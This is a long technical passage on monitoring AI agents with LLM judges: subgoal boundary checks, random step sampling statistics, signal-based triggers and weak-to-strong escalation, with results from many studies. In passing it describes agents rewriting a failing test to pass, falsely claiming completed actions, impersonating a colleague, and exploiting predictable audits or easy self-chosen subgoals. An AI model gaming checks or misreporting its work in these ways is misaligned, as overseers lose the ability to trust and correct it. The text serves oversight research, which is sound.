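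Subgoal verdicts hide some mistakes. A judge that places a completion one step too late gets two steps wrong but the subgoal right. This may be why the same model with its reasoning turned off scored 67.8 on completion per step but 83.8 per subgoal. Subgoal verdicts are useful for measuring how far agents get, but not for finding the step that went wrong. Wang and colleagues derived the subgoal verdicts from step verdicts made in one reading of the whole run, so they didn't test a judge that reads only at the boundaries.

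*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tests unit size more directly. Six language models reviewed an agent's planned actions, with the same actions placed in windows of five different lengths. Each judge's score was the share of bad plans it caught minus the share of good plans it rejected. In both domains tested, all six scored highest with windows of one or two actions. With longer windows, they rejected more good and bad plans alike, without getting better at telling them apart. These judges reviewed actions before they ran, so the result may not fully apply to checks on finished work. It still suggests that a judge at a subgoal boundary should answer a narrow question, such as whether the subgoal is complete, rather than approve or reject the whole segment.

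### The same state by different routes

The narrow question has its own weakness because it concerns only a state, which an agent can reach by acceptable or unacceptable routes. After step 30 of the calendar run, for example, the test passes because the agent rewrote the test.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations in successful runs on τ-bench, where agents handle airline and shop customers and the score depends mainly on the final result. They gave GPT-5 the company's rules and the full transcript of each run. It flagged violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, including any false alarms. The violations included breaking a rule, misstating a price, and claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done. In coding, *AgentLens* (2026) classifies 10.7% of passing runs as "lucky passes", in which a weak process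 led to a correct result, with a range of 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Most of these runs relied on brute-force attempts or left the solution incomplete, which is less serious than breaking a customer's trust.

Mohammadi's customer-service experiment gives exact detection rates for six kinds of fault, each planted in 50 runs. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter judge that checked every step with the same model reading only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It also includes a hypothetical program that checks perfectly whether the agent refunded the right amount or passed the case on when it should have. The program's rates follow from how Mohammadi built the faults.

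| Planted fault | Perfect check of the outcome | Judge reading the reply | Judge reading the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the refund policy | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Issued a refund without checking eligibility | 50% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunded the wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped before finishing | 100% | 100% | 96% |
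| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| All faults | 42% | 61% | 86% |
| False alarms on clean runs | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Even a perfect outcome check misses more than half of the faults. It catches skipped eligibility checks only when they also lead to a wrong refund.

Most of the reply judge's detections don't show that it noticed the fault, though its results appear better. The first four faults don't change the reply, so the judge received the same text as in the matching clean run and gave the same verdict. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, and a fault planted in one of those 13 cases looked like a detection. Compared with the matching clean runs, it flagged early stops 66 percentage points more often, invented promises 16 points more often, and the other four faults no more often. A test of a boundary judge on planted faults should therefore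 also include the same cases without the faults.

A judge must read the steps to catch those four faults, but what it is asked to assess also matters. In a later run, Mohammadi gave the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. The model still caught all the refunds that skipped the eligibility check or had the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of the 50 wrong lookups. A boundary judge that reads the whole segment but answers only whether the subgoal is complete would probably miss the less obvious faults in the same way.

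The step judge was poor at checking the reply. It caught one invented promise, a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. It also did worse on faults that an agent produced on its own. When the same model acted as the agent in 60 cases, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all early stops. The judge that read the steps caught six of these and flagged four of the other 47 runs. The judge that read only the reply caught 11 but flagged 18 of the other 47.

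A sensible combination is to have the judge assess results at the boundary and have a program check every step for forbidden actions, as ToolSandbox does with its minefields. Rules that prescribe the correct route are riskier. Mohammadi wrote one that required the standard order of tool calls. It caught all 50 wrong lookups without flagging a clean run, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed. In most of those 27 runs, the agent had only handed the case to a colleague more than once.

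### Runs that don't fit the subgoals

A good agent may skip a subgoal because it has found another way. In the calendar example, a programmer who spots the fault while reading the code may fix it without first writing a script to reproduce it. ToolSandbox allows some freedom of order, so the agent can look up the contact before or after turning on cellular service, but it must do both. DynSTEER's majority rule has a similar limit, because a milestone that appears in four of six plans becomes part of the required graph even though two plans manage without it. Cao and colleagues also found tasks in τ-bench whose definitions leave out valid solutions. Developers should therefore investigate a skipped subgoal rather than automatically count it as a failure. Wang and colleagues largely avoided the problem by excluding tasks whose subgoals don't depend on one another, so their judge's high scores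 on completion come from the easier case.

Agents can also undo a subgoal after completing it. Chong and colleagues measure progress as the share of subgoals completed by each turn, and take the area under the resulting curve to reward early progress. They assume that a completed subgoal stays completed, so the curve can never fall. DynSTEER likewise never rechecks a milestone after accepting it. If a later edit breaks an earlier fix, neither method lowers the agent's measured progress.

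Testing earlier subgoals again at each new boundary can catch damage to a subgoal the agent had already completed. For a task with nine subgoals, this means 45 tests instead of nine, which is practical if a program runs them but takes a lot of compute if a language model does. Repeating all the tests once at the end requires fewer tests, but by then the agent may have based later steps on the damaged result. The developer also has to mark which subgoals should last, since an agent that turns on the cellular service to send a message may be right to turn it off afterwards.

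Open research is the hardest case because nobody can list the intermediate results beforehand. An agent looking for the cause of an unexplained measurement may read and experiment for a hundred steps before it produces a result, and a rule like DynSTEER's would stop it long before then. Without a result to test, the judge has to assess whether the agent is making progress and whether its current aim is achievable. The best judge in OSWorld-Pro did worst on these two questions. It also overestimated feasibility, labeling the aim infeasible in 5.1% of steps, while people did so in 15.3%.

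The agent could instead announce its next intermediate result and how to test it, and the judge could assess the proposal before the work starts and the result afterwards. This creates boundaries where none existed, but the agent can choose easy subgoals. The risk is greatest in training, where methods such as BEACON and MileGPO base rewards on subgoals and an agent may learn only to pass the check. For open-ended work, a fixed interval is often safer, even if some checks come at awkward moments.

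## Checking randomly drawn steps

Developers can check steps at random without listing subgoals or carefully choosing an interval. Once a run has finished, the developer can draw *m* of its *T* steps at random. If the run is still going and its length is unknown, the system can call the judge at each step with a fixed probability, such as 5%. Either way, the agent can't predict which steps will be judged, and the results support conclusions about the unjudged steps. However, most individual faults go unnoticed.

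### The chance of catching a bad step

Suppose *j* of the *T* steps are bad and every set of *m* steps is equally likely. The judge sees no bad step only if all *m* draws come from the *T* − *j* sound ones, so the chance of drawing at least one bad step is

$$1 - \binom{T-j}{m}\bigg/\binom{T}{m}$$

For a run of 200 steps, this gives the following figures.

| Bad steps in the run | Chance that ten draws include one | Same, if the judge misses 30% of bad steps | Draws needed for a 90% chance, with a perfect judge |
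|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.5% | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 16% | 74 |
| 20 | 66% | 52% | 21 |

Random checks therefore suit faults that an agent repeats, such as editing code without running the tests. They are poor at catching a fault that happens once and decides the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting that one step would have turned failure into success, provided the rest of the run went well. Rahman and colleagues describe the deletion of the only copy of an experiment, a fault that is just as rare and even harder to repair. A developer who wants a 90% chance of seeing such a step has to check 90% of the run's steps, so a program that checks every step for forbidden actions is the better option.

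Randomly drawn steps also contain the consequences of mistakes more often than their causes. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid actions were the most common mistakes but mostly resulted from earlier ones, while the mistakes that started a failure were usually in reasoning or planning. A reviewer who checks random steps may well learn that a run is failing without learning why.

### Estimating an error rate

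If *x* of the *m* drawn steps are bad, *x*/*m* is an unbiased estimate of the run's error rate. Any single estimate may be wrong, but the average over all possible draws is exactly *p* = *j*/*T*. With a perfect judge, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\cdot\frac{T-m}{T-1}$$

If 20 of a run's 200 steps are bad and ten steps are drawn at random, the estimated error rate has a standard deviation of 9.3 percentage points, almost as large as the 10% error rate itself. A sample from one run is therefore nearly useless on its own. Drawing ten steps from each of 100 such runs and averaging the estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.9 points.

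The same idea works when some steps are more likely to be drawn than others. Inverse-probability weighting divides each observed result by its chance of being drawn:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\ \text{drawn}}\frac{y_t}{\pi_t}$$

Here *y*ₜ is 1 if step *t* is bad and 0 otherwise, and *π*ₜ is the probability of drawing it. A bad step with a 5% chance counts as 20 bad steps. The estimate is unbiased because each step contributes *y*ₜ/*π*ₜ with probability *π*ₜ, which averages out to *y*ₜ. This requires the developer to know every probability, and none can be zero. If the system decides on each step independently, the variance is

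$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t^2\,\frac{1-\pi_t}{\pi_t}$$

If each step in the example has a 5% chance of being checked, the standard deviation is 9.7 points, slightly higher than before because the number of checks now varies. Very small sampling probabilities can make the variance much larger, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a method meant to limit this.

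Pinterest uses this kind of weighting every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is more likely to pick widely seen and risky posts, has a language model label them, and then corrects for the unequal chances. Using a model instead of human reviewers cut the cost more than tenfold.

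When faults are rare, Dobi and colleagues warn, false alarms can dominate the estimate. Suppose 2% of an agent's steps are bad, and the judge misses 30% of them and flags 5% of sound steps. It will flag 6.3% of steps, three times the true rate, and more draws won't fix this. If *r* is the share of bad steps the judge catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the correction is

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{flagged}} - f}{r - f}$$

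which gives (0.063 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 2%. But it works only if *r* and *f* are right for the runs in question.

A safer correction is to have a person label a random sample of the steps as well. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses a simple version, which measures how far the judge's rate exceeds the person's on the sample and subtracts the difference. The corrected estimate is unbiased for any judge, but it can be less precise than an estimate from the person's labels alone. In the example, with 10,000 steps judged and 500 labelled, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with 0.63 points for the 500 labels alone.

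*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* uses a better estimator for whole runs. Applied to steps, the estimator replaces each verdict with the estimated chance that a step with that verdict is bad, here 22% for flagged steps and 0.6% for the others. It then corrects the remaining error using the person's labels, weighted by inverse probability. The standard deviation falls to 0.58 points, only slightly lower than with the labels alone. When faults are rare, a judge saves much human work only if it raises very few false alarms.

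### Why steps from the same run tell less

These calculations treat the steps as independent, but steps from the same run resemble one another. A difficult task or a bad plan can cause many errors in one run, while the next run has none. This is a problem for a developer who wants to know how often the agent errs in general.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With *m* steps from each run, the variance grows by a factor of

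$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *ρ* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through the case *ρ* = 0.1 for test prompts built from shared templates. Applied to a budget of 1,000 checks, it means that ten steps from each of 100 runs are worth 526 independent steps, and 25 steps from each of 40 runs are worth only 294. One step from each of 1,000 runs would keep the full value.

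*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating the standard error from the results, so the developer doesn't have to guess *ρ*. The formula accounts for how much scores in the same group, here a run, vary together around the average. If all the steps in each run had the same score, each run would count as a single observation.

Ignoring grouping in the data can produce false findings. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found a difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping tasks by repository cut this to 3.5%.

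The spacing of the sampled steps also matters, because one error tends to lead to another. At the rates Rahman and colleagues measured in computer-use runs, ten steps scattered at random over 200 would give about as much information as 9.1 independent steps, while ten consecutive steps would give only as much as 3.6. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that nothing else makes steps in a run alike, and real runs also differ in difficulty. Scattered steps are still better for measurement, but they give the judge less context for each step.

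### What a single step hides

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run had 98 actions, so a randomly drawn step would most likely be one of those turns and, seen alone, would show an agent patiently waiting for an answer.

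In 72% of the failed runs in that study, evidence contradicting the agent's error appeared in the record before the run failed. A judge that sees only a few neighbouring steps may not receive that evidence. The median distance from the original fault to the failing output was 67% of the run. Some faults also involve more than one step, such as repeating an action that has already failed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) lists these among the errors that judges commonly overlook.

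How much context the judge needs depends on the definition of a bad step. The annotators in Rahman and colleagues' study marked a step as an error only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. To apply this definition strictly, a judge needs the instructions and everything up to that step. It should not see later steps, because knowing what happened next could bias its judgment.

Supplying all this can cost more than sampling saves. If each step is 2,000 tokens, a judge that reads the full history before each of ten randomly drawn steps in a 200-step run reads about 2 million tokens. Reading the whole run once takes 400,000. Caching reduces the difference in cost, but random sampling mainly saves money when most of the expense is in the assessment, such as paying a person or running a set of tests.

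More context can also make the judge less accurate. In *AgentProcessBench*, judges' accuracy on individual steps was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on the longest quarter of runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successful runs in the shortest third, but 18–48% in the longest. Longer runs may be harder to judge for other reasons, so neither result shows that length alone causes the drop.

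A reasonable compromise is to give the judge the task, the rules, the drawn step and the few steps before it, and let the judge request earlier parts of the record. If the judge still can't decide, a person should judge that step. Dropping the step would bias the estimate, since the steps that are hardest to judge may also be the most likely to be bad.

### Checking one answer in ten

Randomly skipping checks delays any decision that requires a certain amount of evidence. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, measured this delay with a system that decides which of a model's answers to release. The system withholds every answer until it has strong evidence that answers above a confidence threshold fail no more often than an agreed limit. In the sparse version, it checks a random share *π* of the answers and divides each result by *π*. Khosravi and Huo prove that this multiplies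 their upper bound on the expected wait by at most 1/*π*.

They tested this on maths questions, with a failure limit of 40%, 2,000 rounds and 20 repeats.

| Share of rounds checked | Calls to the verifier | Round of first certification | Answers released | Failures among released answers | Repeats that broke the limit at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
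| 50% | 1,000 | 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 405 | 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 199 | 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

Checking a tenth of the rounds made the wait ten times as long and halved the share of answers released. The failure rate stayed below the limit on average, but it exceeded the limit at some point in more of the repeats. With only 20 repeats, that increase could be chance. When a language model did the checking, at 3.16 seconds per call, the judge's total time fell from 105 minutes to 10.5, but the wait became about eleven times as long.

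The rounds were separate questions, not steps of one run. The lesson about waiting should still apply to steps, because collecting a given number of verdicts takes ten times as long if the judge sees only a tenth of them. But at that rate, a 200-step run yields only about 20 verdicts, and they are related to one another, so a developer would have to collect this kind of evidence over many runs.

Checking results as they arrive also makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every run contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of simulations. A confidence sequence, which uses wider intervals designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%.

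### Checks the agent cannot predict

So far the agent has behaved the same whether or not anyone checks. If it can learn from being caught, random checks may also prevent faults. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and cost of being caught. A check deters when

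$$\pi\,(R_{\text{pass}} - R_{\text{caught}}) > g$$

where *π* is the probability of a check, the bracket is the reward the agent loses if caught, and *g* is its gain from misbehaving. At a checking rate of 5%, the loss has to exceed 20 times the gain. If the judge misses 30% of the faults it sees, the loss has to be nearly 29 times the gain.

This assumes that the agent responds to incentives. Agarwal and colleagues require only that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent thinks about rewards. The penalty also has to reach the agent, which can happen through the reward during training, although rare, large penalties make that signal noisy. A deployed model that doesn't learn from its runs won't change after being caught unless the system records the penalty or changes what the agent may do.

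Telling the agent about incentives may not be enough. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two language models in 240 runs and found no detectable effect on task success from describing incentives in the prompt. In Su's separate simulation, a contract that paid bonuses for verified results reduced the share of claimed successes that were false from 33% to 15%. But Su had programmed the simulated agent to respond to verification, so the result doesn't show how a real agent would behave.

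The agent must also be unable to predict the checks. Su treats predictable audits as equivalent to none when an agent games the system, because the agent can misbehave whenever no audit is due. Even random checks can become predictable if the agent knows that a run has exactly ten and can see each one happen, since it then knows after the tenth that no more are coming. Deciding independently at each step whether to check it avoids this. If the judge doesn't need to intervene during the run, drawing the steps after it ends also works.

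Deterring faults and catching them can require different checking rates. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) compares a firm that benefits only when people stop gaming its rules with one that also benefits from catching those who continue. Which firm needs the higher audit rate depends on how much people gain from gaming.

Deterring faults can also lead to less checking. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor's payoff rises with each fault it catches and falls with each audit it runs. Strong penalties make faults rare, so auditing is no longer worthwhile and the auditor checks less, which makes misbehaviour worthwhile again. A developer who cuts the checking rate whenever the judge finds little creates the same cycle. If the aim is deterrence, the rate should depend on what the agent could gain from misbehaving, even when recent checks have found nothing.

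## Calling the judge when a cheap signal suggests trouble

Random checks treat every step alike, and a fixed interval takes only the step count into account. A trigger examines each step and calls the judge only when something about that step looks wrong. The system repeats a short loop throughout the run:

1. The agent proposes an action or completes a step.
2. The system computes a signal, a number meant to show how likely the step is to be bad.
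3. If the signal crosses a threshold, the judge assesses the step. Otherwise the agent continues.

At step 30 of the calendar run, for example, the agent proposes to rewrite a failing test. Suppose a small model scores the proposal 0.15 out of 1, below the threshold of 0.2. The system then holds the action and calls the judge. Because the system computes the score before the action runs, it can also stop a deletion or a payment in time.

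Many signals cost little. It is much harder to find one that picks out the steps where a check would help.

### Signals and their costs

The cheapest signal is a by-product of the agent's own writing. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If the model gives all the probability to one next token, the entropy is 0. If it splits the probability equally between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69, and among ten, it is 2.30. The system can average the entropy over an action's tokens or take the highest value. This needs no extra computation, but the developer needs access to the probabilities. Oh and colleagues point out that most frontier models don't consistently provide them.

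The system can also ask the agent's model whether its latest step was right, and read off the probability of the answer "True". In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens the model had to read for each question, using an agent built on Gemma, an open model from Google. It read 7,559 tokens, about as many as for one of the agent's own steps, but only 33 when the context was cached.

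A separate model can score the action instead. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a decision model, which reads a step and picks an answer without writing text. It cost 0.03 to 0.17 cents per task, compared with 1.3 to 2.3 cents for ordinary language models used through a provider. Plain code also worked well as a trigger. Agents completed 68.0% of tasks with only code checks and 57.1% with only the decision model's questions, and both raised about 0.3 flags per task.

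Some scorers also report how far to trust their scores. A process reward model gives each step of a solution a score, often the estimated chance of eventual success. A score of 0.5 may mean that half of all attempts succeed from there, or that the scorer has no idea. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a scorer called BetaPRM to tell these cases apart. It outputs a success probability *μ* and a concentration *κ*, which is higher when the estimate deserves more trust. Together they define a distribution over possible success rates, with standard deviation

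$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

At *μ* = 0.7, *σ* is 0.20 if *κ* is 4 and 0.06 if *κ* is 50. For each partial solution, the training data includes how many of 16 continuations reached the right answer, and the scorer learns to assign a high probability to that count. A developer could call the judge whenever *σ* is high, even for a step with a good score.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested BetaPRM on maths problems with images, not on agent runs. They used *σ* to decide when to stop generating solutions and which ones to rework. Compared with an ordinary scorer whose uncertainty was √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by about 2 points on average, and used fewer tokens in seven. The two scorers gave different values of *μ*, so *σ* may not account for all of the improvement.

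The phase of the work is another possible signal. A coding agent usually explores the code, writes a fix, validates it and then declares the task finished. A developer might check only that last phase, which a program can often detect from the command that submits the work.

### Where to set the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to start from the budget. To check 4% of steps, the developer sets the threshold at the signal value that 4% of steps exceeded in earlier runs. This controls the cost, but some of the checks may not be worth making.

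If earlier runs also show how often steps with a given signal turned out to be bad, the developer can do better. Let *p* be that chance. As before, *r* and *f* are the shares of bad and sound steps that the judge flags, and *c* is the cost of a check in agent steps. Measured the same way, *g* is the work saved by catching a mistake and *h* the work wasted by a false alarm. A check is worthwhile when *prg* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*)*fh*, which means

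$$p > \frac{c+fh}{rg+fh}$$

Suppose a check uses the equivalent of four steps, catching a mistake saves 30, and a false alarm wastes ten. If the judge catches 70% of bad steps and flags 5% of sound ones, a check saves more steps than it uses on average only when the chance of a mistake is above 21%. For an agent that errs on 5% of steps, a signal that triples the risk is too weak to justify a check, because it raises the chance of a mistake to only 15%.

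The formula assumes that *g* is the same at every step, but in practice some mistakes hardly matter and others can no longer be fixed by the time the judge reviews them.

### SWE-VERIFIER: a small model that picks the steps

*SWE-VERIFIER* tests triggers on coding agents in detail. When the trigger fires, the agent proposes alternative actions from the same point. The judge then picks the one to carry out, rather than inspecting finished work.

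The researchers ran a preliminary study to see which steps should get this treatment. The agent, MiniMax-M2.7, worked on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At each selected step, it proposed five actions and judged them itself. For the rows that depend on the phase, a separate 27-billion-parameter model labelled each step.

| Steps at which the agent compared alternatives | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
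|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The researchers conclude that the choice of steps matters, because the closing phase did best and every fifth step did worst. But the two differ by eight tasks out of 500, and every setting except the baseline was run only once. Three baseline runs had a spread of 1.4 points. If that is a standard deviation and the other settings vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is larger than any gap in the table.

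The cost differences are too large to be noise, but the figures for the four phases exclude the cost of labelling. The 27-billion-parameter model had to read every step to find the 4% in the closing phase. The study does support the claim that comparing alternatives at a few steps costs far less than comparing them at every step, with no visible loss in tasks solved.

For the full system, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do both jobs. It scores each action the agent proposes, and the agent carries out the action if the score is above the threshold. Otherwise, the system collects three candidate actions and the model picks the best.

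The training data started from 500 successful runs by two stronger models. At each step, the researchers sampled five actions from weak and strong models, removed near-duplicates, and ran the rest. GPT-5.6 read the results and scored each action. The small model learned from 30,000 of these scores to predict an action's score without seeing its results. The best version writes a checklist for the proposed action, then scores the action against it.

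| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| All steps, agent judges itself | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| All steps, untrained small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Best of three complete runs, agent picks | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
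| Triggered steps, trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

The trigger fired on 3.43% of MiniMax's steps, or about 1.6 times per run, and the agent solved about nine more tasks out of 500. If each figure averages three runs, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors for MiniMax and 2.5 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek result is also more reliable, because the researchers chose MiniMax's thresholds using 202 of the same 500 tasks but used one untuned threshold for DeepSeek. All four versions of the small model, including one with no special training, improved both agents. So some of the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The cost figures leave out the small model, which has to score every step.

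Checking more often didn't help. On the 202 tasks, which the researchers picked because their results varied more, MiniMax alone solved 68.5%. One version of the small model raised this to 72.3% when it triggered on 0.47% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it compared alternatives at every step. The researchers suggest that the small model is good at detecting a poor proposal but worse at ranking three similar ones, because the actions in its training data differed more.

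A natural response is to let the small model pick the steps and a stronger model choose the action. With MiniMax as the stronger model, the agent solved 73.3% of the 202 tasks, compared with 72.0% when the small model did both. The spreads were 2.6 and 3.8 points, so this is only weak evidence that the stronger model helps.

### Does uncertainty mark the steps where intervention helps?

Unlike SWE-VERIFIER, entropy doesn't require a specially trained model. To test how useful such signals are, Li, Duan and colleagues measured the effect of intervening at each step, whether or not a trigger would have picked it. They collected 1,864 runs by two agents, one built on Gemma and the other on Qwen, on three benchmarks: an online shop, ALFWorld, and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps.

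For every step except the last, the researchers replayed the run to that point, inserted a message and let the agent finish. They used four kinds of message: the agent's reflection on its own progress, a critic's review, a stronger model's choice of the next action, and advice based on past failures. They recorded the change in the final score for each of about 82,000 continuations.

Uncertainty was moderately useful for finding runs that would fail. On AppWorld, a classifier using 14 uncertainty measures ranked a failed run above a successful one up to 73% of the time for Gemma and 71% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. Oh and colleagues tested three simpler signals on customer-service tasks and got between 47% and 69%.

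Uncertainty was much less useful for finding the steps where advice would help most. Within each failed run, Li, Duan and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much advice helped at each one. For the best signal, the agent's own probability that its step was right, the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. For every signal, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of runs. The signals that best identified failed runs were not the ones that best identified the steps where advice helped.

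Knowing exactly where the agent went wrong would not have solved this. In runs that an intervention could rescue, interventions helped most in the middle, but the first error that a judge found in hindsight was in the last third. Interventions even helped less at steps the judge considered wrong than at steps it considered right. Advice probably works best before the agent commits to a mistake. This matters more to developers who want to correct runs than to those who only want to count errors.

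Sending a message at a random step also harmed successful runs, lowering their average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this drop may come from rerunning the rest of the task, since a run that already has full marks can only stay level or get worse. Still, if a trigger fires on a sound run and the agent acts on the message, the harm can far outweigh the expense of the check.

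Li, Duan and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured gains, with all 14 signals as input. They set its threshold by a harm budget. With a budget of 10%, for example, the threshold is the value that only 10% of successful training runs ever reach. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 1.0 to 25.9 points, with an average of 7.8. It beat the best of five existing uncertainty triggers in 11 of the 12 combinations.

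Those results used the advice based on past failures. With the critic's review, which is closest to a judge's verdict, Gemma gained between 0.2 and 5.6 points. Setting up the method also takes many agent runs, because the developer has to rerun the agent from every step for each new benchmark, agent and type of intervention.

### Entropy-triggered search

*EGSS* (Mao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the agent's choice of tool to guide a search for bug fixes. This entropy was low at most steps, because the agent was nearly certain to take a particular action, such as reading or editing a file, but it was much higher at a few. At those few steps, the system samples four versions of the next action, and a judge with 8 billion parameters scores them on criteria such as consistency, choice of tools and diagnosis of the bug. The system continues the most promising partial runs until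 it has several candidate fixes, then uses tests and a vote among models to pick one.

With eight candidates, the full system raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that Kimi-K2-Instruct solved from 63.2% to 72.2%. Much of that gain comes from having eight candidates and better tests. A fairer comparison is between the search and eight ordinary attempts, with the same simpler method used to choose among candidates in both cases. On that comparison, the search raised the share of tasks solved from 66.4% to 70.0% for Kimi and from 68.2% to 71.0% for another model, GLM-4.6. It also used 28% fewer tokens on average than repeated attempts.

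Even this comparison combines the effect of the entropy trigger with that of the judge. Separating them would require running the same search at the same number of randomly chosen steps.

### Escalating from a weak judge to a strong one

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison on a different task in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their judges compare two answers to the same prompt, not steps of an agent run. The weak judge is an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the strong one is DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving its verdict.

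The weak judge can be unsure because the two answers are about equally good, in which case a stronger judge may not help much. It can also be unsure because the pair is unlike its training data, and then a stronger judge may know better. Xu and colleagues escalate only on this kind of uncertainty, which they measure as

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here *φ* is the weak judge's numerical description of the pair, Σ is larger in directions that the training data covered poorly, and *λ* is a scaling factor. The value is close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows for unfamiliar ones. The weak judge computes it in the same pass as its verdict.

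They tried several thresholds on two sets of comparisons with known answers, and each time also escalated the same number of pairs at random.

| Test | Share escalated | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs escalated | Accuracy, random pairs escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
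| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Escalating pairs at random raises accuracy roughly in proportion to the number of calls to the stronger judge. Escalating the most uncertain pairs gained 4.3 of the 5 available accuracy points on RewardBench with 42.5% of the calls. On RM-Bench, it gained only 13.9 of 20.1 points with 44.1% of the calls, because the weak judge made many of its mistakes on pairs with low uncertainty.

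Uncertain pairs also took the strong judge longer. When it was called on 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs, the whole evaluation took 3,007 seconds with uncertain pairs and 2,615 with random ones. At equal time instead of equal calls, the advantage of choosing uncertain pairs falls from 4.8 points to about 3.4.

The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the combined judge to train a model. On one benchmark, the model won 29.8% of comparisons when the system had escalated 18.3% of pairs based on uncertainty, 28.5% when it had escalated about as many at random, and 28.1% when it had escalated none.

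### Confident mistakes

A trigger based on uncertainty doesn't fire when the agent is confidently wrong. At step 14 of the calendar run, the agent has no doubt that it should use the editing tool, so the entropy of its tool choice is close to zero. It edits the wrong function, but that function formats times and is a plausible place for the bug, so a small scorer may well approve the edit.

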